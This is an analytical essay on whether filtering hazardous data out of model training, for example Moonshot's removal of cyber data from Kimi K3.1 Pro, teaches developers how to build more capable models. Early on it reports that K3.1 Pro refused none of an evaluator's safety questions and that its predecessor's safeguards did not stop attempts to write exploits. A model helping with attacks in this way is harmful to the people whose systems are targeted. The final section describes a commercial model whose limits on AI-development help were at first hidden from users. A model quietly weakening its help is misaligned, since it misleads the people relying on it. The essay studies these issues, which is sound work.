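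The evidence on how K3.1 Pro compares with other open models is mixed. On Moonshot's test it came just behind DeepSeek's model, which would mean its release added little to what hackers could already download. But Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro scored highest of any open-weight model on cybersecurity benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator. Both results are compatible with Moonshot's stated aim, which concerns the limit across all models, open or closed. Colville adds that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was only three points ahead of K3.1 Pro on one key benchmark.

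Artificial Analysis also found that the model refused none of its questions on safety grounds. British and American government evaluators had found the same weakness in K3. According to NIST, the American standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. If Colville's account is right, removing the data was the main restraint on K3.1 Pro, so a small effect from the removal matters more than it would in a model that also refused hazardous requests.

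### Why the removal changed so little

K3.1 Pro kept what K3 had learned in pretraining, because Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. Rathi and Radford's medical filter lost most of its effect when they started it partway through pretraining, and Moonshot started its filter after pretraining had finished. K3's pretraining text presumably included a good deal about software flaws from the public web, although Moonshot has not published a breakdown of that text.

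Exploiting software also depends heavily on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, running it, interpreting errors and persisting through a long task. Colville reports that Moonshot's team attributed the improvement in hacking largely to better general coding data. Biothreat questions, by contrast, depend on specialised facts that a filter can keep out of the training data. Moonshot's hacking test gives the agent many of the relevant facts through the source code and a hint, and filtering does not stop a model from using what is in its prompt.

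A developer could also filter the pretraining text, but could not remove general programming text without losing the coding ability it sells. Hazard filtering may therefore work much better for pathogens than for hacking.

### What the comparison could tell Moonshot

Comparing the two versions is an ablation, and it gives Moonshot information about which data builds which skill. Moonshot has not described using the comparison for that purpose, so what it learned can only be inferred.

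Moonshot now has an estimate of how much the security material contributed to exploit-writing. It also has a checkpoint with the material and one without, and could run both through the several dozen benchmarks in its results table. If the unfiltered version scored two points higher on general coding, Moonshot would have a reason to put more security tasks into a future closed model, because the tasks would be teaching something broader than hacking. If the two scored the same, it could spend the training time on other exercises without hurting general coding. Outsiders see only the released version's scores on these benchmarks.

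The published comparison has limits as a source of such lessons. Moonshot removed text and exercises together, so the 9.5 points do not show which of them mattered. Four versions would separate them:

- nothing removed
- only the mid-training text removed
- only the reinforcement-learning tasks removed
- both removed

It is also unclear how closely the two published versions match, though a capability team inside the company would know. Maier calls the unfiltered one a checkpoint, and The Indian Express calls it a similar version. If the two had different amounts of training, or if other exercises replaced the removed ones, the gap between them would also reflect those changes.

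Moonshot may have learned more from finding the two sources than from the final score, because its staff had to work out which parts of a large training mixture were raising one skill. A team that wanted better results in financial analysis could use the same procedure, starting from a skill that was rising and looking for the data behind it.

### Other Chinese developers

Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent also reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing that model.

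These companies had a reason to publicise such steps. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and the draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of leading models. A company that hopes to keep publishing weights benefits from a record of restraint, which is a reason for caution about claims that give no numbers. There is less reason to doubt Moonshot's figures, because a score of 81 per cent on a test of real exploits does not make its model look harmless.

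### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It wrote in their model card that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining text, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for its 2024 model GPT-4o.

The card does not give the filters' precision or recall, the share of text they removed, or a comparison with an unfiltered model. The failure that Casper and colleagues reported may therefore have occurred because the classifier missed too much hazardous text, the threshold was too lenient, or the models reconstructed the knowledge from harmless biology text.

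OpenAI tested the finished models in another way, by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It reported that the fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, one of its closed models. This test measures how dangerous the released model could become, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release it. It shows little about the filter's effect, because an unfiltered gpt-oss might also have fallen short of o3. Anthropic's paired runs do measure the filter's effect, but on a model the company built for research.

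### Models of DNA and proteins

Developers of biological models have been more precise about what they left out. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learns from DNA the way a language model learns from text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3-open, the downloadable version of its protein model, without viral proteins or proteins from a U.S. government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

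Both teams reported that their models lost ability mainly on viruses. Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes badly, and its predictions of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses were close to chance. ESM3-open remained competitive at predicting protein structure in general but did poorly on the effects of viral mutations. The developers wanted poor results on viruses, but these results also make the models less useful to researchers who design vaccines. To separate the effect of the exclusion from a model's other weaknesses, researchers need to compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full data. Maiwald and colleagues later made this comparison possible for protein models of a different design.

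These exclusions are easier to check than Moonshot's because biological databases record the organism each sequence came from, so another team can apply the same rule and get nearly the same training set. Nobody can do that with "cyber-related data", because its boundary depends on Moonshot's own judgement about millions of pages and exercises. Filtering by an organism's name also requires no classifier or threshold, so developers learn little from it about choosing text.

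### Beam's general filter

Beam's developers acknowledge in their November 2026 report that their filter for sexual content and personal data does not yet target individual harms. This disclosure is more useful than a statement that a company filtered its data for safety, which could describe anything from Beam's approach to a system like the one O'Brien and colleagues built.

Tools for finding sexual content and personal data are common, and a developer who uses them learns little that a quality team would not already know. This limits the spill-over from hazard filtering to quality research. If other developers also rely on such tools, much of the hazard filtering done for released models so far has involved little new research.

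### What developers disclose about useful text

Developers who publish their work openly give much more detail about quality selection. The reports on SmolLM2 and Olmo 3 include proportions, rejected alternatives and the number of small runs behind each choice. Some larger projects publish some of these details. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, gives the planned share of each language and each kind of text for every stage of pretraining. The kinds of text include academic papers, science and engineering text, and instructions with responses.

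The SK Telecom team also reports that the first training stage stopped after 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion scheduled tokens, while the later stages used their full 1.4, 0.22 and 0.14 trillion. One more column in such a table would be enough to show what share of each category a hazard filter removed.

*Motif 3* (2026), a report on another South Korean model, names the public collections behind most of the model's text, though it says its list of sources is not exhaustive. About 70 per cent of the 12.5 trillion tokens come from data that Nvidia released, some of it after further filtering. The team started with a mixture of 19 data sets and changed the proportions during training. Nvidia's choices about quality therefore affect another developer's model, and a hazard filter applied to the same collections would affect it too.

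Moonshot discloses less about selection. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the company pretrained that model on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on its successor, attributes an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency to changes in architecture together with better training and data recipes. Moonshot AI's launch post, also titled *Kimi K3*, explains the architectural changes at some length but gives no details of the data recipes. An outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the architecture and how much from the training and data recipes. If the architecture contributed a factor of 2, for example, the recipes contributed 1.25, but if it contributed 1.5, they contributed about 1.67.

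Moonshot has published a comparison of results with and without the data it removed, but no such comparison for the data it selected. A company gains little by revealing a good data recipe, which competitors could copy. Publishing results on hazard removal reveals less and helps the company answer regulators. The amount a company discloses is therefore a poor guide to how well it removes hazardous data or selects useful data.

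### Which practice is more mature

Quality selection is more mature than hazard filtering. Developers share classifiers and corpora, train on each other's filtered text, and have public, independently tested methods for choosing thresholds and proportions. Detailed recipes for hazard filtering are public for research models, but developers of released models have mostly published short statements about their filtering. Developers have not agreed on a definition of hacking text, and their tests can be small, as Moonshot's appears to be.

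The gap is narrower for biological models, where a database label can define what to remove, and widest for hacking, where harmful skills are hardest to separate from useful ones. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well but is not perfect.

An outsider assessing a hazard filter in a released model would want to know how the developer defined the target, the classifier's error rates on real text, the share of tokens removed, and how filtered and unfiltered versions scored on the same tests. Moonshot has published such a comparison for a single test. For quality selection, leading companies mostly withhold their thresholds, final proportions and the results of failed experiments. Outsiders also can't easily learn whether the same staff and code serve both purposes, which would show most directly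 how easily lessons pass from hazard filtering to capability work.

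## How large the spill-over is likely to be

No company has disclosed what its capability researchers learned from a hazard-filtering project, so outsiders can only estimate the spill-over. The estimate depends on what a project produces, how much of that helps make models more capable, and how much the developer already knew. AI risk researchers have long faced a more general version of this problem, because many kinds of safety research also make models more capable.

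### Differential progress and capabilities externalities

In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a policy he called differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial value, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore argued that they should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. By this standard, a hazard filter can be worth building even if a laboratory learns something about capability from the work, as long as the work advances protection more than capability.

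Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the idea to individual research projects. A team that wants to improve model A on a safety test could produce model B, which does better on the test and is otherwise the same, or model C, which does better and is also more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika call model C's extra general capability a capabilities externality. It may make the model safer, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, or more dangerous, because it can do more damage if misused. They ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and prefer research that does not change general capability.

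They also recommend that researchers measure how far their method advances its safety goal and whether it can be used to increase general capability. A hazard filter can look harmless on the second measure if researchers test only the filtered model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resemble model B, with biothreat scores near chance and general scores that barely changed. But a method such as Anthropic's canary score will find pages on geometry as easily as pages on nerve agents. Spill-over comes from the method and from what researchers learn while using it, so a paired run can miss it entirely.

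Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety researchers must sometimes advance capabilities in order to study future systems. They replied that the rest of the field will do this anyway, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. Their reply also suggests that accidental spill-over does limited harm, because it mostly brings forward discoveries that others would soon have made.

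### The case for a large effect

Building either kind of filter involves the same stages, so a hazard team practises most of the skills of a quality team. However, the stages are alike partly because hazard researchers took data and methods from published work on quality. A laboratory learns nothing new about capability from a method its quality team already uses, so it gains only where the hazard team had to invent something. One possible example is Rathi and Radford's finding that labels for whole sentences are nearly good enough to train a classifier of single tokens.

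Data attribution would produce more spill-over if it worked well. The same ranking of training text serves both purposes, so a hazard team that made attribution accurate and practical to run on trillions of tokens would have solved a central problem in choosing useful text. So far, the accurate methods need too much computing for a pretraining corpus, and the scalable ones are inaccurate. None of the three published hazard filters described earlier uses attribution. Spill-over from attribution therefore depends on hazard researchers making a discovery that quality researchers, who have more money, are also looking for.

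AI agents could carry lessons from one kind of research to the other more easily than people do, though the indirect evidence suggests that a head start helps them little. But agents would let a laboratory run many more hazard experiments. Even if the laboratory learned very little about capability from each one, it could learn a good deal from a hundred times as many, until there was nothing new to learn.

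The best argument for a large spill-over is that experiments on filtering hazardous text show which text builds which skill. Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that the choice of replacement text was a subtle but important part of the experiment, and that adding general biology text made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A capability team could use that lesson to decide how much biology to include. Casper and colleagues list the link between training data and the capabilities that emerge from it as an open problem for safety. Solving it would also teach developers a great deal about how to build stronger models.

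These lessons cover only the subjects around a hazard, such as virology, chemistry and computer security. A laboratory could also learn the same lessons from an ablation designed for the purpose. But those subjects matter commercially. Drug companies want models that understand biology, and Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that hacking and general programming skills are learned from much the same data.

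### The case for a small effect

Large laboratories almost certainly spend far more on selecting useful text than on removing hazardous text, though none publishes the figures. In public research, the two fields use more similar amounts of computing. The five models in *Deep Ignorance* would have used up to 78,000 H100-hours, at about 15,600 for each full training run, which is nearly as much as the ablations behind FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. But the FineWeb team trained more than seventy models and varied the data in dozens of ways, while the five models in *Deep Ignorance* differed only in how strictly their training data was filtered for text on biological threats. Hazard researchers use most of their computing to confirm that one filter works in a fairly large model, so they learn little about the many other choices in a training mixture.

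Safety researchers also do most of the visible borrowing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies rarely publish their data recipes. Outsiders would probably not know if a capability team had borrowed a method from its safety colleagues.

The effect is also likely to be small because hazard labels cover narrow subjects. A developer who used them to find more text on those subjects would strengthen a model's dangerous skills but add little to its general ability.

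Hazard teams also aim to choose a final filter that leaves general scores unchanged, and a capability team learns almost nothing from an unchanged score. But before choosing it, hazard teams train models with filters that are too strict, and a capability team can learn from the damage those filters do to general scores.

### What the Safetywashing test can show

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a test of whether a safety score actually measures capability. They use their title, *Safetywashing*, to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They worry about this partly because readers tend to accept research as safety work when it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher.

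They ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability and put every test on the same scale. They then combined the results into one capability score for each model, using principal component analysis. This method gives each test a weight, chosen so that the combined scores spread the models as far apart as possible. One such score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation among the models. Finally, the team ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, with every safety test arranged so that higher meant safer, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

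ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means opposite ones. Ren and colleagues report these values as percentages and treat anything below 40 per cent as low.

TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81 per cent with capability, so a developer could get a better score just by training a larger model. The three parts of WMDP had correlations between −81 and −88 per cent, because more capable models know more dangerous facts and so get worse safety scores. Ren and colleagues conclude that hazard tests are not prone to safetywashing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a similar reason to expect a negative correlation, since safety tests judge potential harm, and GPT-5 can help with weapon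 design in ways that GPT-2 cannot.

A hazard team therefore cannot get a good WMDP score by making its model generally better, but it may still have learned something useful for capability along the way. The test would be more relevant to filter research if researchers applied it to filters instead of models. They would train the same model on text from many different filters and check whether the filters that removed more hazardous knowledge also produced more capable models. A clearly positive correlation would mean that a search for better hazard filters also finds better quality filters.

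The five models in *Deep Ignorance* allow a rough trial. Ranked from most to least biothreat knowledge with the options hidden, they run from the unfiltered model to the one with strict filtering in both stages. Ranked by their average on the four general tests in the earlier table, they come out in a different order. The squared differences in rank add up to 28, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 28) / (5 × 24) = −0.4

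The correlation depends heavily on which general test is used. It is −0.97 with MMLU alone and exactly 0 with LAMBADA alone. None of these figures is evidence that removing biothreat text makes a better general model. But the MMLU scores differ by only 1.7 points from best to worst, and a rank correlation does not measure the size of the differences.

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary that Ren's team posted online, raised the related point that a score can follow capability closely but with so shallow a slope that nobody could use it to advertise progress. One of the researchers agreed that the spread of scores matters too. Another reader objected that the correlations describe past models. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their most capable models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive without any change in the test. The researcher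 accepted this and thought the method made most sense when all the models came from the same class or family. Filter experiments meet that condition by design, because only the data differ.

A later study also suggests caution about correlations based on only a few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of the safety of AI agents. With 7 models, two of the tests seemed to be negatively related, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the groups of 7 drawn at random from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Spearman's correlation between two unrelated rankings of *n* filters has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 for five filters and 0.2 for 26. Doing 26 training runs at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* would use about 400,000 chip-hours, so researchers would have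 to rely on small proxy models.

A shared test format can also create a false connection between scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that tests with the same format sometimes agree more closely than tests meant to measure the same quality. One common test of social bias ranked models much as tests of reasoning did. WMDP and MMLU are both multiple-choice tests, so a filter that removed many exam papers could lower both scores by making the model worse at answering multiple-choice questions. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the filter had damaged general knowledge.

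### What transfers, and to whom

A correlation test shows whether better hazard filters also make better models, but even if they don't, a developer can learn something useful from filtering research. The other approach is to take the six outputs of a filtering project and judge how much of each would be new to a capability team. The table gives these judgements, which are based on the evidence in earlier sections.

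| Output | Does it help with capability? | Does a leading laboratory already have it? | Does a smaller developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Little, except within the subject | It has its own labels for quality | It can use public quality labels |
| Trained classifier | Little, except to find more text on the subject | It could train a similar one quickly | Some are public |
| Scanning software | Almost entirely | Yes | Good public versions exist |
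| Procedure for paired runs | Mostly | Yes | It can read about it, but may lack practice |
| Measured results | Partly, mainly for neighbouring subjects | Many of them, from its own ablations | Few |
| Skill of people or agents | Mostly | Yes, in its quality team | Often not |

A simple formula turns such judgements into a number. For each output *i*, let *e*ᵢ be its share of the project's effort, *t*ᵢ the part that would help with capability, and *n*ᵢ the part that the developer did not already know. Then

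spill-over = Σ *e*ᵢ × *t*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ

The result is the share of the project's effort that also counts as new capability research. The next table uses invented figures to show how the calculation behaves. The last two columns give each output's contribution as a percentage of total effort.

| Output | Effort *e* | Useful part *t* | New to leading laboratory | New to small developer | Leading (per cent) | Small (per cent) |
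|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Trained classifier | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Scanning software | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 2.70 |
| Paired runs | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4.80 |
| Measured results | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| Skill | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 3.5 | 17.7 |

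On these figures, 100 days of hazard research would give a leading laboratory the equivalent of three or four days of new capability research, and a small open developer nearly 18 days. Both developers do the same project, so this fivefold gap comes entirely from differences in what they already knew.

The leading laboratory's total depends most on how much it did not already know, which is also the hardest input for outsiders to observe. If the laboratory had known nothing beforehand, its total would be about 45 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent. If every output were fully useful for capability, the total would rise only to 11 per cent. Putting all the effort into a single output would make the total between 1 per cent, for labels or a classifier, and 6 per cent, for skill.

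For the leading laboratory, measured results are the largest and least certain part of the spill-over. The total would be 2.4 per cent if only 5 per cent of these results were new, and 6.5 per cent if 60 per cent were new. Their contribution could shrink over time, because quality filters seem to help less as computing grows, so the best thresholds will matter less.

The spill-over also depends on the size of the project. Suppose the leading laboratory has twenty people selecting useful text for every one removing hazards, and that progress is proportional to effort. Its hazard team would speed up data selection by 3.5/20 per cent, or about 0.18 per cent, which is less than a day a year. A small developer with two quality researchers for every hazard researcher would gain about 9 per cent, or roughly a month a year. But it starts far behind, so it would spend most of the extra month learning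 what larger companies already know.

The formula leaves out rare, large discoveries. Most filtering projects may teach a laboratory almost nothing about capability, while one in a hundred produces a much better attribution method. An average of 3.5 per cent could hide that pattern, so a funder worried about the rare case would want to know which projects were looking for general methods. The formula also assumes that a developer uses each lesson once, but an agent's notes could go to ten teams or into the training data of the next model.

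### Choices that change the effect

Developers can reduce the spill-over without abandoning hazard filtering, though some obvious measures help less than they seem to. A team might publish its classifier but withhold the ranked list of documents with their scores. This keeps a ready-made index of dangerous text off the internet, but anyone with the classifier and a public corpus can rebuild it. The full scan in *Deep Ignorance* took 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost less than $10,000 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour or less. Withholding the classifier as well would protect the list better, but other developers would then have to build their own filters.

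Capability teams would learn more from the measured results, especially the curves showing how scores on harmless subjects fall as a filter tightens. A developer could publish those scores only for the threshold it chose. Anthropic did this in part, plotting its curves but giving numbers for only one threshold. However, other safety researchers need the full curves to judge whether the filter removes too much harmless knowledge. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing open-weight models needs openness about research methods and evaluations, and hazard filtering has few comparable results. Secrecy would also leave the lessons with the company that ran the experiment, which is often one of the most advanced. Publication shares them with smaller developers and reduces that company's advantage.

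A team can also reduce spill-over by building narrow tools instead of general ones. A word list drawn from papers on biological threats has few other uses, while a fast program for scoring any corpus with any classifier can be used for any kind of filtering or selection. The reduction is modest, because good general tools are already public. If the small developer in the example downloaded its scanning software and spent the time saved on labels, its spill-over would fall from 17.7 to 15.7 per cent. For the leading laboratory, the difference would be about a tenth of a percentage point. General methods of attribution are a greater concern, because nobody yet has one that works at full scale.

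When agents do the research, a developer can restrict their objective to removing hazards. The agents still need some check on harmless ability, and the lessons for capability come from that check. The developer could give agents a simple pass or fail instead of separate scores for chemistry, biology and code. It could also keep their notes and logs away from the capability team and out of the next model's training data. If these measures blocked all the skill and half of the measured results, the leading laboratory's total would drop from 3.5 to 1.9 per cent and the small developer's from 17.7 to 10.9 per cent. However, agents with less feedback would probably need more attempts to find a good filter, and outsiders would have to trust the company to keep the two sets of files apart.

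### A line drawn by a commercial model

Anthropic has tried a different kind of restriction on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's support page, the model's safeguards block a narrow set of tasks in developing leading language models, such as the infrastructure for distributed training, the design of AI chips and some low-level programming for unusual chips. The examples do not include choosing training data.

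O'Brien has described running into these safeguards during his own safety research, which involves pretraining models. He could use Claude Fable to launch and monitor training runs without trouble, but the safeguards flagged ambitious work on infrastructure efficiency, especially the analysis of detailed records of how the chips spend their time. Such requests go to Claude Opus, a less capable model, and he did not yet know how much this would slow him down. He called it the first case in which safeguards on AI research might materially affect his own work.

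This is one researcher's experience, but it shows that a developer can at least roughly separate some kinds of AI research from others. In his case, the line fell between running an experiment and making the machinery faster. Filtering hazardous text and selecting useful text would probably fall on the same side, since both mostly involve labelling text and running matched experiments. A safeguard of this kind would therefore do little to limit spill-over from filtering research.

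Another of Anthropic's safeguards could even affect the hazard project more. Fable 5 also blocks many questions about virology and toxicology, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how small classifiers redirect them to Opus 5. An agent labelling pages about pathogens might trigger those classifiers, while an agent grading school textbooks would not.

The way a developer enforces such a line also matters. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic at first limited the model's help with developing leading language models without telling users. After complaints, it apologised and made the switch to another model visible. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* welcomed the change but argued that it did not fully restore trust. A hidden limit would also spoil the results of experiments with AI agents, since researchers could not tell whether a filter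 had failed because the idea was bad or because the model's help had been deliberately weakened.
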